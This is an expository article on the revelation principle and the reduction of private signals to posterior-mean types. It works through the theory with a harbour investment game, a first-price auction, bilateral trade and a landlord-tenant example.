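# The revelation principle and the reduction of signals to posterior-mean types in games with multiple equilibria

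## Games with private information: signals, types and equilibrium

Game theory studies decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Players often do not know everything that affects their payoffs. A bidder, for example, knows what a painting is worth to her but has to guess what it is worth to her rivals. Economists call these games of incomplete information. Mechanism design studies the same games from the position of the person who writes the rules of an auction, a vote or a subsidy scheme. The rule-maker must predict how players will act when they know things the rule-maker does not. Both fields rely on a way of describing private information that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968.

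### Dominance and multiple equilibria in a game of two firms

Two firms are each deciding whether to build at a new harbour. A firm that waits gets 0. Firm i gets theta_i if it invests and the other firm invests too, and theta_i − 1 if it invests alone, so theta_i is the value of the project to firm i and 1 is the loss from having no neighbour. Suppose for now that both firms know both values, theta_1 = 3/2 and theta_2 = 1/2. The payoffs, firm 1's first, are then:

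| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 invests** | 3/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 0, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Firm 1 earns more by investing than by waiting, whether firm 2 invests (3/2 against 0) or waits (1/2 against 0). One action *strictly dominates* another when it gives a player a strictly higher payoff against every combination of actions the other players might take, so investing strictly dominates waiting for firm 1. Firm 2 initially has no dominant action, since waiting earns it 0 and investing earns it 1/2 if firm 1 invests but −1/2 if firm 1 waits. But if firm 2 is confident that firm 1 will not choose a dominated action, it can rule out the bottom row, where firm 1 waits. Firm 2 then earns 1/2 by investing and 0 by waiting, so both firms invest.

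This procedure is *iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies*, and a game is *dominance-solvable* when deletion leaves one action for each player. (The full definition of dominance also allows an action to be dominated by a random mixture of other actions.) The procedure requires fairly little of the players. Firm 1 must compare its own payoffs and firm 2 must trust firm 1 to do so, but neither has to guess which action the other has chosen.

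If theta_1 is lowered to 1/2, the firms are alike. Investing earns a firm 1/2 if the other also invests and −1/2 if it doesn't, while waiting earns 0, so deletion removes no strategies. The usual tool here is *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies each of which is a best reply to the others. This game has three equilibria: both firms invest, both wait, or each invests with probability 1/2. Both waiting is an equilibrium because a firm that invested alone would lose 1/2. Both firms prefer the equilibrium in which they invest, but a firm that expects the other to wait does better by waiting too, and the definition of equilibrium does not rule out that expectation. Games of this kind are called *coordination games*.

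### Harsanyi's problem and his solution

Suppose next that each firm knows only its own value. Firm 1's choice depends on what it expects firm 2 to do, and therefore on what it thinks theta_2 is. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks theta_1 is, and on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 thinks firm 1 thinks about theta_2. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for slow progress in the theory of such games. A first-level expectation is a probability distribution over payoff functions, a second-level expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and so on. With n players, each player needs n − 1 first-level expectations and (n − 1)² second-level ones.

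His solution was to replace the game with one that standard methods could handle. He first reduced every kind of ignorance about the rules to ignorance about payoffs. For instance, not knowing whether a rival has a certain strategy available is equivalent to not knowing whether that strategy would give the rival a payoff so low that they would never use it. He then averaged out whatever no player knows, using each player's own probabilities, so that payoffs became expected payoffs. He collected everything a player knows privately, about payoffs and about the other players, into a single variable, and called each possible value of it a "type" of that player. Finally, he supposed that a lottery draws all the players' types at once from a joint probability distribution. Every player knows the distribution but sees only their own type. Game theorists now say that "nature" makes the draw and call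 the distribution the *common prior*.

The new game resembles poker, in which everybody knows the deck and the rules but nobody sees the other players' hands. Harsanyi illustrated it with two firms competing on price, each unsure of the other's costs and finances and of how much the other knows about its own. This situation can be modelled with four chance events. Two determine the firms' costs and finances, and two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm observes the two events that concern itself. The joint distribution of all four events determines what each firm expects about its rival, what it expects its rival to expect, and so on.

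Harsanyi offered the lottery as a schematic picture of how the situation arose, as seen by an outsider who knows everything the players all know but none of their private information. The lottery need not be a real event. Reinhard Selten suggested a variant to him in which each type is a separate player who picks a strategy before a lottery selects which types play. This variant makes it clear that every type optimises on its own behalf.

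The replacement is legitimate only if each player's beliefs in the original game equal the conditional probabilities that the prior generates. If they do, every equilibrium of either game is also an equilibrium of the other, as Harsanyi proved in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*.

### Signals, types and Bayesian Nash equilibrium

Let each firm's value be either high (3/2) or low (1/2), with this common prior:

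| | theta_2 = 3/2 | theta_2 = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **theta_1 = 3/2** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **theta_1 = 1/2** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Before acting, each firm receives a survey that reveals its own value. A player's *signal*, written s_i, is whatever the player privately observes before acting, which here is the survey. A *type* is a label that summarises a player's private information inside the model. In this example the signal and type are equivalent because the survey is exact. Real signals are noisier and may also contain much information about things other than theta_i.

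After seeing its signal, a firm updates the prior by Bayes' rule to form its *interim belief*. A high firm thinks its neighbour is high with probability (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4, while a low firm puts that probability at 1/4. A *type space* lists each player's possible types and assigns each type a belief about the unknown quantities and the other players' types. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) informally describes a type as determining a player's "tastes and thoughts".

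The beliefs in a type space need not come from a common prior. In the table, firm 1 always gives odds of 3 to 1 that its neighbour shares its value, so the product of its odds when high and its odds when low is 9. Under a common prior, firm 2's odds must have the same product, because for both firms it equals (3/8 × 3/8)/(1/8 × 1/8). If firm 2 believed the two values were independent, its product would be 1, and no joint distribution could generate both firms' beliefs. Harsanyi called such games inconsistent. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* he showed that a common prior, where there is one, is essentially unique. He also advised analysts to try a consistent model first unless they had special reasons not to, and most of the field has followed this advice.

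A strategy in this setting is a function from types to actions. A *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every type does best given its interim belief and the others' strategies. In symbols, for each player i, each type t_i and each alternative action a_i,

E[u_i(σ_i(t_i), σ_−i(t_−i), theta) | t_i] ≥ E[u_i(a_i, σ_−i(t_−i), theta) | t_i],

where u_i is i's payoff, σ_i is i's strategy and the subscript −i stands for everyone else.

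For a high firm, investing pays at least 1/2 and so dominates waiting. A low firm that invests expects 1/2 − 1 + P, where P is the probability it assigns to its neighbour investing. If low firms wait, P is 1/4 and investing would bring a low firm −1/4, so waiting is optimal. If low firms invest, P is 1 and investing brings 1/2, so investing is optimal. There are therefore two equilibria in pure strategies and a mixed one in which low firms invest with probability 1/3. Iterated deletion removes waiting for high firms but nothing else. Before the surveys arrive, a firm's expected payoff is 1 in the equilibrium where everyone invests and 5/8 in the one where only high firms do.

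If we swap the entries of the prior, the firms have different values with probability 3/4, and a low firm thinks its neighbour is high with probability 3/4. After the first round of deletion, P is at least 3/4, so investing brings a low firm at least 1/4, and waiting is deleted in the second round. The game is now dominance-solvable, and everyone invests. The payoff functions are the same, and a low firm's project is still worth 1/2 to it, so its belief about its neighbour alone determines whether the game has one equilibrium or several.

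### Belief hierarchies and the universal type space

Harsanyi's model implies the full regress of beliefs about beliefs, though he designed it to avoid writing that regress down. Under the first prior, when firm 1's value is high, its *first-order belief* is certainty that theta_1 = 3/2 together with probability 3/4 that theta_2 = 3/2. Its *second-order belief* also covers firm 2's first-order belief. Firm 1 believes that with probability 3/4 firm 2 is high and so gives probability 3/4 to theta_1 = 3/2, and that with probability 1/4 firm 2 is low and gives it only 1/4. The same table determines the third and all higher orders. The complete sequence is the type's *belief hierarchy*.

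Interim correlated rationalizability is a relative of iterated deletion that repeatedly removes actions that are never a best reply. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris showed in 2007 that the actions surviving m rounds depend only on a player's first m orders of belief, a result that Gossner and Veiel (2026) recount in *Strategic Type Spaces*. In the harbour game with the swapped prior, waiting is eliminated for low firms in the second round because of their second-order belief that the neighbour probably knows its own value to be high.

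In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir largely settled whether every hierarchy of beliefs fits into some type space. They constructed a single *universal type space* that contains every *coherent* hierarchy, meaning one whose orders agree wherever they overlap. For example, a firm's hierarchy is incoherent if its first-order belief gives its neighbour a 3/4 chance of being high but its second-order belief implies a 1/2 chance.

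Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave a more elementary construction in 1993, which Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, sets out for two players. It starts with all hierarchies of beliefs, each consisting of a belief about the state, a belief about the state and the other player's first-order belief, and so on, and keeps the coherent ones. A theorem of Kolmogorov's shows that each coherent hierarchy determines one probability distribution over the state and the other player's whole hierarchy. Some coherent hierarchies may still give positive probability to the other player's hierarchy being incoherent, so the construction removes them, then removes those that give positive probability to the ones just removed, and so on indefinitely. The remaining hierarchies correspond one-to-one with beliefs about the state and the other player's remaining hierarchies. They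 therefore form a type space, and every ordinary type space maps into it in a way that preserves beliefs.

The construction needs some mathematical structure on the set of states. In *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) gave an example of a state space without that structure where a coherent hierarchy of beliefs belongs to no type in any type space. This problem does not arise with finite sets of values or ordinary real-valued payoffs.

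The more practical problem with belief hierarchies is their size. Gossner and Veiel point out that even with two possible states, first-order beliefs fill an interval, second-order beliefs are distributions over the states and that interval, and every further order repeats the step. Games are hard to solve on such a large object, so modellers look for shorter labels. The hierarchy also doesn't fully determine behaviour. Ely and Pęski (2006), in *Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability*, showed that two type spaces can encode the same hierarchies and still lead to different play, because one of them has *redundant types*, which are different types of one player with the same hierarchy.

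### Mechanisms and implementation

So far the firms have taken the rules as given. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that somebody chooses. In *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, Whitmeyer (2026) defines it as a finite set of messages for each player and a rule that turns each combination of messages into an outcome, possibly a random one. Together with the players' types and preferences, a mechanism forms a Bayesian game like the ones above. In a *direct mechanism*, the only messages are the types, so each player reports a type, truthfully or not.

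Suppose a harbour authority wants both firms to build regardless of their values. Its simplest mechanism has each firm send the message "invest" or "wait" and then requires the firm to do what it said, which reproduces the harbour game. Under the original prior, both firms always build in some equilibrium, so the mechanism achieves *partial implementation*. But in the equilibrium where low firms wait, both firms build only when both are high, which happens with probability 3/8. The mechanism therefore does not achieve *full implementation*, which requires every equilibrium to give the desired outcome. Under the swapped prior it does, because only the desired equilibrium remains.

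In *Implementation Theory*, Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) call a social choice rule "implemented" only if, in every state of the world, the set of equilibrium outcomes equals the set of outcomes the planner regards as optimal. They add that whether a rule can be implemented may depend on the solution concept. An authority that settles for partial implementation relies on the firms to play the equilibrium it prefers, and nothing in the harbour game obliges them to.

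Theorists simplify games like these with two transformations. The revelation principle changes the mechanism, replacing the designer's original rules with a direct mechanism in which players report their types truthfully. The second transformation changes the information. It replaces each signal s_i with the posterior mean m_i, the expected value of theta_i given that signal, and treats player i as though theta_i were known to equal m_i exactly. Both replace the original game with a new one, and an equilibrium may carry over while others vanish or new ones appear. We therefore need to establish whether each transformation preserves one chosen equilibrium or the whole set.

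## How the revelation principle replaces a mechanism with truthful reporting

A designer looking for the best auction has no obvious list to search, because bidders could submit one number or ten, take turns, or send messages in a code that the designer invents. The revelation principle narrows the search. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives the standard statement that an incentive-compatible direct mechanism can replicate any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. A direct mechanism is *incentive compatible* when truthful reporting is an equilibrium, so the designer only has to search among direct mechanisms with that property.

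### The proof

Take any mechanism, and let g be the rule that turns its messages into outcomes. Let σ be one of its Bayesian Nash equilibria, in which type t_i of player i sends the message σ_i(t_i). Because σ is an equilibrium, no type gains by sending any other message a_i:

E[u_i(g(σ_i(t_i), σ_−i(t_−i)), theta) | t_i] ≥ E[u_i(g(a_i, σ_−i(t_−i)), theta) | t_i].

The designer now builds a device that plays σ on the players' behalf. Each player reports a type r_i, which may be false. The device looks up σ_i(r_i), the message that type r_i would have sent, does the same for everyone else and applies g to the result. If σ_i involves randomising, the device randomises with the same probabilities. This device is a direct mechanism with the rule

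h(r_1, …, r_n) = g(σ_1(r_1), …, σ_n(r_n)).

When everyone is truthful, h produces the same outcome as the original mechanism for every combination of types. It remains to check that truth is a best reply. Suppose type t_i reports r_i while the others are truthful. The device then sends σ_i(r_i) for player i and σ_−i(t_−i) for the others. But type t_i could have sent σ_i(r_i) in the original mechanism, and the equilibrium condition with a_i = σ_i(r_i) rules out any gain from doing so. Therefore, for every player i, every true type t_i and every false report r_i,

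E[u_i(h(t_i, t_−i), theta) | t_i] ≥ E[u_i(h(r_i, t_−i), theta) | t_i].

This is the *incentive-compatibility inequality*. Both sides condition on the true type because a lie changes the outcome but not the player's beliefs about theta or the other players. The argument works for any labels a model uses as types, including posterior means.

### A first-price auction

Two bidders each submit a sealed bid for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder knows their own value v, and the two values are independent and uniform on [0,1].

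In equilibrium, each bidder bids half their value, v/2. Suppose the rival does this, so the rival's bids are uniform on [0,1/2]. A bid of b, up to 1/2, wins with probability 2b and earns 2b(v − b) on average. This is largest at b = v/2, where the derivative, 2v − 4b, is zero. Bidding above 1/2 doesn't help because a bid of 1/2 already wins for certain.

In the corresponding direct mechanism, the auctioneer asks both bidders for their values, gives the painting to whoever reports the higher one and charges the winner half of their report. If the rival is truthful, a report of r wins with probability r, and the expected payoff is

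r(v − r/2) = v²/2 − (v − r)²/2.

The last term is the loss from misreporting, so the payoff is greatest at r = v. For example, a bidder with v = 0.8 expects a payoff of 0.32 from reporting truthfully and 0.30 from reporting either 0.6 or 1. Those two false reports have the same consequences as bids of 0.3 and 0.5 in the original auction, where the bidder preferred to bid 0.4. The auctioneer's expected revenue is 1/3 in both versions, half the expected higher value.

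The first-price auction could count as a direct mechanism, since bids and values are both numbers between 0 and 1, but it isn't incentive compatible, because a bidder who bids their full value never makes a profit. In the new version, the auctioneer halves each reported value, so bidders no longer have a reason to halve it themselves.

### Finding the limits of every mechanism

In the auction, we knew the equilibrium before we built the direct mechanism, but economists more often use the principle to find out what no mechanism can achieve. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. Both can gain from trade unless the object is worth 80 to the seller and 20 to the buyer.

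Suppose a mediator asks the buyer and seller for their values and, whenever both can gain, has them trade at the midpoint. If the buyer is honest, an honest seller with value 0 gets a price of 10 or 50, which averages 30. The same seller could claim a value of 80 and trade only with the 100 buyer, at a price of 90. This raises the seller's expected revenue to 45, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

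Myerson then looks at every plan of a symmetric kind. Call the seller with value 0 and the buyer with value 100 "eager", and the other two types "reluctant". Two eager traders always trade at 50. An eager and a reluctant trader trade with probability q, and the eager one then gains y. An eager trader is honest if

qy/2 + 50/2 ≥ q(100 − y)/2,

which simplifies to q ≤ 25/(50 − y). A reluctant trader will take part only if y is at most 20, so q can be at most 5/6. The traders therefore miss a mutually beneficial trade with probability at least 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. By the revelation principle this limit also applies to haggling, sealed offers and any other voluntary procedure that treats the two sides alike, and nobody has to analyse those procedures one by one.

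### From Gibbard to Myerson

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the first version of the principle to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) confirmed the conjecture that every significant voting system without an element of chance sometimes rewards voters for misrepresenting their preferences. He derived this from a theorem about *game forms*, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. He showed that only a trivial game form gives every player a dominant strategy whatever their utilities are. A dominant strategy here only has to do at least as well as any alternative against everything the others might do, which is a weaker requirement than in the harbour game.

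The composition in the proof above also relates a voting scheme v to a game form g. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, writes it as v(P_1, …, P_n) = g(σ_1(P_1), …, σ_n(P_n)), where P_k is voter k's preference ordering and σ_k maps it to the strategy that honestly represents it.

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, made the composition a general theorem. If every player has a dominant strategy for each possible set of preferences, the planner can select one such strategy for each and build h from them, and truthful reporting is then a dominant strategy in h. The dominant-strategy version doesn't use beliefs, because the inequality holds against every combination of reports. The Bayesian version is easier to satisfy because the inequality has to hold only on average, but Dasgupta and colleagues pointed out that the planner then has to know the players'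 subjective probabilities about one another.

Several economists reached the Bayesian version independently in the late 1970s. Myerson's *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* circulated from July 1977 and was published in a journal in 1979. In 1982 Myerson extended the principle to situations where players also take actions that the designer cannot observe or dictate, such as choosing how hard to work. The designer acts as a mediator who collects confidential reports and then privately recommends an action to each player. A mechanism is incentive compatible in this setting if everyone reporting honestly and obeying the recommendations is an equilibrium.

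The proof again works by simulation. Given an equilibrium of some other institution, the mediator computes the possibly dishonest reports the players would have sent, the instructions they would have received, and the possibly disobedient actions they would have taken. The mediator then recommends those actions. Myerson remarks that a player who gained by deceiving this mediator would also have gained by deceiving himself in the original equilibrium.

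To write the condition down, let π(a | r) be the probability that the mediator recommends the action profile a after the reports r. A deviating player can combine a false report with a plan δ for replacing each recommended action with another. For every true type t_i, every report r_i and every plan δ, we need

E[Σ_a π(a | t_i, t_−i) u_i(a, theta) | t_i] ≥ E[Σ_a π(a | r_i, t_−i) u_i(δ(a_i), a_−i, theta) | t_i].

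These inequalities are linear in the probabilities π, so with finitely many types and actions, the designer can find the best mechanism by linear programming. *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) starts from this consequence of Myerson's result.

The harbour game shows how recommendations work. Suppose neighbours probably share a value, as under the original prior, and the harbour authority can only give advice. It wants to reproduce the equilibrium in which only high firms invest, so it asks each firm for its value, advises the firm to invest if the reported value is high, and advises it to wait otherwise. A low firm that is honest and obedient waits and gets 0. If it ignores the advice, or reports a high value and then obeys, it invests and expects −1/4, as in the original game. The advice has to be private because a low firm that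 could see its neighbour had been advised to invest would invest too and earn 1/2.

### One equilibrium at a time

The proof fixes one equilibrium, and the designer builds h from it alone. Under the original prior the harbour game has three equilibria, so the construction yields three direct mechanisms if the authority can enforce its decisions. If the authority starts from the equilibrium in which everyone invests, it makes both firms build regardless of their reports. If it starts from the one in which only high firms invest, it makes a firm build only if the firm reports a high value. If it starts from the mixed equilibrium, firms that report a low value build with probability 1/3. The truthful equilibrium of each mechanism reproduces the outcome of one equilibrium of the original game, and the proof establishes nothing about the other two. The proof also doesn't rule out untruthful equilibria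 of the direct mechanism.

Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complained that people often misread the principle as giving a sufficient condition for implementation when it gives only a necessary one. A rule for choosing outcomes satisfies the incentive-compatibility inequality if and only if some mechanism has an equilibrium that produces it, so incentive compatibility is necessary and sufficient for partial implementation. It is only necessary for full implementation, because the players may play a different equilibrium of that mechanism.

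*The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2024) splits the construction into steps, which shows where the other equilibria can get lost. The designer deletes every message that no type sends in the chosen equilibrium, copies any message that several types share so that each type has its own, and renames the messages after the types. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium survives the deletion because removing options that nobody chose cannot create a profitable deviation. In the auction, for instance, deleting the bids above 1/2 leaves the equilibrium intact. But unused messages can matter for full implementation, because the option to send one may rule out an unwanted equilibrium.

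Deleting unused messages can also make the revelation principle fail under interim correlated rationalizability, the relative of iterated deletion introduced earlier. A message that one player never sends may still justify another player's choice, because the other player might expect it. Rubbini gives a counterexample in which only an indirect mechanism implements the desired rule under this solution concept. The revelation principle therefore holds for particular solution concepts, and a designer who relies on rationalizability instead of equilibrium cannot assume it holds.

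### What the designer knows and what players can say

To build h, the designer has to know σ, which depends on the players' beliefs. Suppose the auctioneer charges the winner half the report, but high values are more common than the auctioneer thinks, so that a bidder's value is below x with probability x² instead of x. Against a truthful rival, a bidder with value v who reports r expects to earn r²(v − r/2), which is greatest at r = 4v/3 for values up to 3/4. Bidders therefore exaggerate, and the auctioneer would have had to charge two thirds of the report to make truthful reporting an equilibrium.

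Whitmeyer examines a designer who knows only that the common prior lies in some set. The revelation principle holds in every environment only if all the priors in the set give each type the same beliefs about the other players. If at least two players have at least two types each, the designer must therefore know the prior exactly.

An indirect mechanism can do better than a truthful direct one when the players know the prior and the designer does not. In one of Whitmeyer's examples, the prior determines which of two outcomes is better for the designer on average. One agent shares the designer's interests but has no private type. The other has a type but wants outcome 0 whatever its type. The designer can let the first agent choose the outcome. A truthful direct mechanism cannot match this under both priors, because the first agent has no type to report and the second would never make a report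 that led to outcome 1 more often. Treating knowledge of the prior as part of each agent's type removes this obstacle.

The proof also assumes that any type can send any other type's message as easily as that type can. Suppose an official gives a licence to anyone who shows a diploma. Replacing the diploma with the question "are you qualified?" would not reproduce the outcome, because unqualified applicants, who have no diploma to show, could still say yes. To reproduce it, the designer has to ask for evidence as well as a report.

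In 2007, Jesse Bull and Joel Watson proved a revelation principle for cases in which agents can support their claims with evidence. It requires the evidence to be "normal", meaning that each type has one most informative way of proving its claims. *Screening for breakthroughs* (2020) applies this principle to an agent who privately learns when a breakthrough occurs and can prove it then or later. Disclosing promptly is the most informative option, so the condition holds and the designer needs to consider only mechanisms in which the agent discloses promptly.

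Communication can also be too limited for direct reporting, as when bidders have values between 0 and 1 but can only answer yes or no. The principle still gives a valid upper limit on what the designer can achieve, but there may be no feasible mechanism that reaches it. Players must also report without seeing one another's reports. In Myerson's trading example with q = 5/6, an eager seller who learned that the buyer was eager would claim to be reluctant and expect 5/6 × 80, or about 67, instead of the 50 from reporting honestly.

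### Limited commitment

The proof assumes that the designer uses the reports only as inputs to the mechanism, which turns them into an outcome. This assumption fails for a landlord who lets a flat for two years but can set the rent only one year at a time. The tenant values each year at either 1 or 3, and the landlord wants to house both types in the first year. If the tenant reports truthfully at the start, the landlord will set the second year's rent equal to the tenant's value.

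A tenant with value 3 therefore gains 2 in the second year by having reported 1. To get that tenant to report truthfully, the landlord must cut the first year's rent by at least 2 for anyone who reports 3. But then a tenant with value 1 will also report 3, take the low first-year rent and move out. No pair of first-year rents gets both types to report truthfully. A landlord who could promise a rent of 1 in both years would not have this problem.

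Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz analysed such problems in 2001 for mechanisms in which the designer sees the agent's message. They found that type reports still suffice to reach the best attainable payoffs, but that the designer must sometimes let the agent lie. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restore truthful reporting by hiding the report from the designer. The agent reports a type to the mechanism, which then publishes an allocation and a probability distribution over the agent's types. In equilibrium, this distribution equals the designer's belief after seeing it.

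Suppose one tenant in four has value 3, and the mechanism publishes the probability 1/4 whatever the tenant reports. The landlord will then charge 1 in the second year, since a certain 1 is better than a 1/4 chance of 3, and the tenant loses nothing by being honest.

Doval and Skreta prove that these mechanisms, together with a public random draw in each period, produce the same set of equilibrium outcomes as all the mechanisms the designer could have offered. The result covers one designer and one agent over any number of periods. The only constraint added to the full-commitment problem is that the designer's later choices must be optimal given the published beliefs. Skreta found in 2006 that a seller of a durable good who cannot commit does best with posted prices, but rationing the good can be strictly better when the seller can also use mechanisms that hide the buyer's report.

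### Competing designers

When several designers compete for the same players, it is not enough for players to report only their types. A bidder at one auction knows what the rival auctioneers have offered, and this affects how she wants to bid. Preston McAfee showed in 1993 that equilibria may require players to report the rival designers' offers along with their types. Those offers may depend on reports about other offers, which leads to an infinite regress. In 1999 Larry Epstein and Michael Peters constructed a space of "universal" mechanisms that handles the regress.

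But *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that universal mechanisms still miss some equilibrium outcomes. In the paper's model, each designer can privately tell different agents different things about how her mechanism works, as when an auctioneer discloses the reserve price to only some bidders. With a single designer and no hidden actions, such disclosures would not change what she can achieve.

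With two designers, signals from a designer to the agents can remove equilibrium outcomes that ordinary mechanisms support and add outcomes that ordinary mechanisms cannot support. In an example of the first effect, the designers have opposed interests, and with ordinary mechanisms the agents can collectively hold one designer to her lowest possible payoff. If she informs a single agent about her decision rule, that agent's preferences align with hers, and the agent no longer cooperates in the punishment. In an example of the second effect, two designers want to coordinate their decisions with the agents' types. One sends each agent a signal that is meaningless alone but reveals her decision when combined with the others' signals. The agents pass the signals on to the second designer without learning the decision themselves.

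Attar and colleagues then prove a new revelation principle for these games. Each agent reports an *extended type*, made up of the agent's own type and the signals received from the other designers, and in equilibrium agents report it truthfully. Additional rounds of communication do not change the set of equilibrium outcomes. Myerson's 1982 paper had already included a model with several designers, in which principals interact and each has their own agents. In *Interacting mechanisms* (2024), Forges, Koessler and Salamanca develop that model and find that several versions of the revelation principle hold in it.

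## How a signal is turned into a posterior-mean type

Unlike the revelation principle, the posterior-mean reduction does not change the rules of a game. For a single buyer, it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### The construction

A buyer's value for an object, theta_i, is 0, 50, 100 or 200, each with probability 1/4. Before deciding whether to buy, the buyer receives one of three signals. Signal A arrives when the value is 0 or 100, signal B when it is 50 and signal C when it is 200. The construction has five steps, which are the same for any player i:

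1. Start from the joint distribution of theta_i and the signal s_i.
2. For each signal, compute the posterior mean m_i = E[theta_i | s_i].
3. Collect all signals with the same posterior mean into one type, labelled with that number.
4. Give the type the total probability of its signals.
5. Let the player know theta_i exactly, and set it equal to m_i.

| Signal | Possible values | Probability | Posterior mean |
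|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 100 | 1/2 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 1/4 | 50 |
| C | 200 | 1/4 | 200 |

Signals A and B both have a posterior mean of 50, so they become one type. In the reduced model, the buyer has type 50 with probability 3/4 and type 200 with probability 1/4. The average type is still 87.5 because the average of the posterior means over all signals always equals the prior mean.

The reduction merges signals A and B and removes the uncertainty that signal A leaves about the value. A buyer with signal A in the original model might get something worthless, while a buyer of type 50 in the reduced model is certain to get something worth 50. The variance of the value is about 5,469 in the original model and 4,219 in the reduced one. The difference, 1,250, is the probability of signal A times the variance that remains after it, 2,500.

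Sometimes only the second change occurs. If theta_i is normally distributed with mean μ and variance v, and the signal adds independent normal noise with variance w, then

m_i = μ + (s_i − μ) × v/(v + w).

Each signal now has a different posterior mean, so the reduction doesn't merge any signals. But the player still doesn't know theta_i, whose variance given the signal is vw/(v + w). The reduced model sets this variance to zero.

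Different signal structures can also lead to the same reduced model. Suppose the buyer learns only whether the value is 200. The remaining values, 0, 50 and 100, average 50, so the types are again 50 with probability 3/4 and 200 with probability 1/4. We therefore can't reconstruct the original signals from the reduced model.

### Why the posterior mean can replace theta_i

The substitution relies on two baseline conditions. The first is that payoffs are affine in theta_i, which means that player i's payoff from the action profile a is

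f_i(a) + g_i(a) × theta_i.

Many standard games have this form. In a first-price auction, g_i is 1 and f_i is minus the winning bid if bidder i wins, and both are 0 otherwise. In the harbour game, g_i is 1 if firm i invests, and f_i is −1 if it invests alone. The second condition is that the pairs (theta_i, s_i) are independent across players. Each player's signal may still be related to that player's own theta_i to any degree.

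Suppose player i has signal s_i and considers action a_i while the others follow the strategies σ_−i. To keep the lines short, write f_i and g_i for the values of those functions at the action profile (a_i, σ_−i(s_−i)). The expected payoff is

E[f_i + g_i × theta_i | s_i]
= E[f_i] + E[g_i] × E[theta_i | s_i]
= E[f_i + g_i × m_i].

The last line is the expected payoff of a player who knows that theta_i equals m_i, so theta_i has dropped out. A buyer with signal A and a buyer with signal B therefore get the same expected payoff from every action, and they have the same best replies. (Showing that whole equilibria carry over takes a further argument, because these two buyers might still choose different best replies.)

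The second line uses independence twice. First, the others' actions depend only on their signals, which are independent of theta_i, so the expected value of g_i × theta_i splits into a product. Second, the expectations of f_i and g_i don't depend on s_i, so two signals with the same posterior mean lead to the same beliefs about what the others will do. Independence failed in the harbour example because the firms' values were correlated.

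The first condition is necessary as well as convenient. If a payoff depends on beliefs only through their mean, then equal chances of 0 and 100 must be worth as much as 50 for certain, and every other mixture of values must be worth as much as its mean. Only an affine payoff has this property, and *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) treats the two conditions as equivalent. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) describes the assumption as a risk-neutral attitude to uncertainty about the state.

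The payoff only has to be affine in some transformation of the quantity that the modeller first wrote down. Suppose a buyer is unsure of the side length x of a square field and values land by area. The payoff is affine in x² but not in x, so the modeller can define theta_i as x² and take posterior means of that. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, require utilities to be linear only in some transformation of the state. The same transformation has to work for every action.

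*Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin 2018) includes a case slightly outside the affine class. A player chooses a number r and loses (r − theta_i)², so the payoff is −r² + 2r × theta_i − theta_i². The last term is not affine, but the choice of r doesn't affect it, so the player still chooses r = m_i. The reduced model therefore predicts the player's action correctly but not the payoff. For example, a player guessing the buyer's value after signal A would guess 50, miss by 50 either way and lose 2,500. In the reduced model, type 50 guesses correctly and loses nothing.

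### Which distributions of posterior means are possible

A modeller who works directly with posterior means needs to know which distributions of m_i some signal could produce. These are exactly the *mean-preserving contractions* of the prior. *Mixtures of Mean-Preserving Contractions* (2019) describes such contractions as the result of collapsing portions of a distribution's probability to their averages. Signal A, for example, collapses the probability on 0 and 100 to 50. The reverse operation, which moves probability outwards without changing the mean, produces a *mean-preserving spread*.

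There is a test for this that uses only the two distributions. Let H_0(x) be the probability that theta_i is at most x, and H(x) the probability that m_i is at most x. If the lowest possible value is 0, then H is a mean-preserving contraction of H_0 when

∫₀ˣ H(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ˣ H_0(t) dt for every x,

with equality when x is the highest possible value. For the buyer, the integrals are:

| x | Integral of H_0 (values) | Integral of H (posterior means) |
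|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

Both integrals are straight lines between these points, so the inequality holds everywhere.

The integral up to x is the expected shortfall below x, which is the average of max(x − theta_i, 0). At x = 60, a value of 0 falls short by 60 and a value of 50 by 10, so the expected shortfall is 70/4 = 17.5. In the reduced model it is 3/4 × 10 = 7.5. Replacing values with their averages can reduce the expected shortfall but never increase it.

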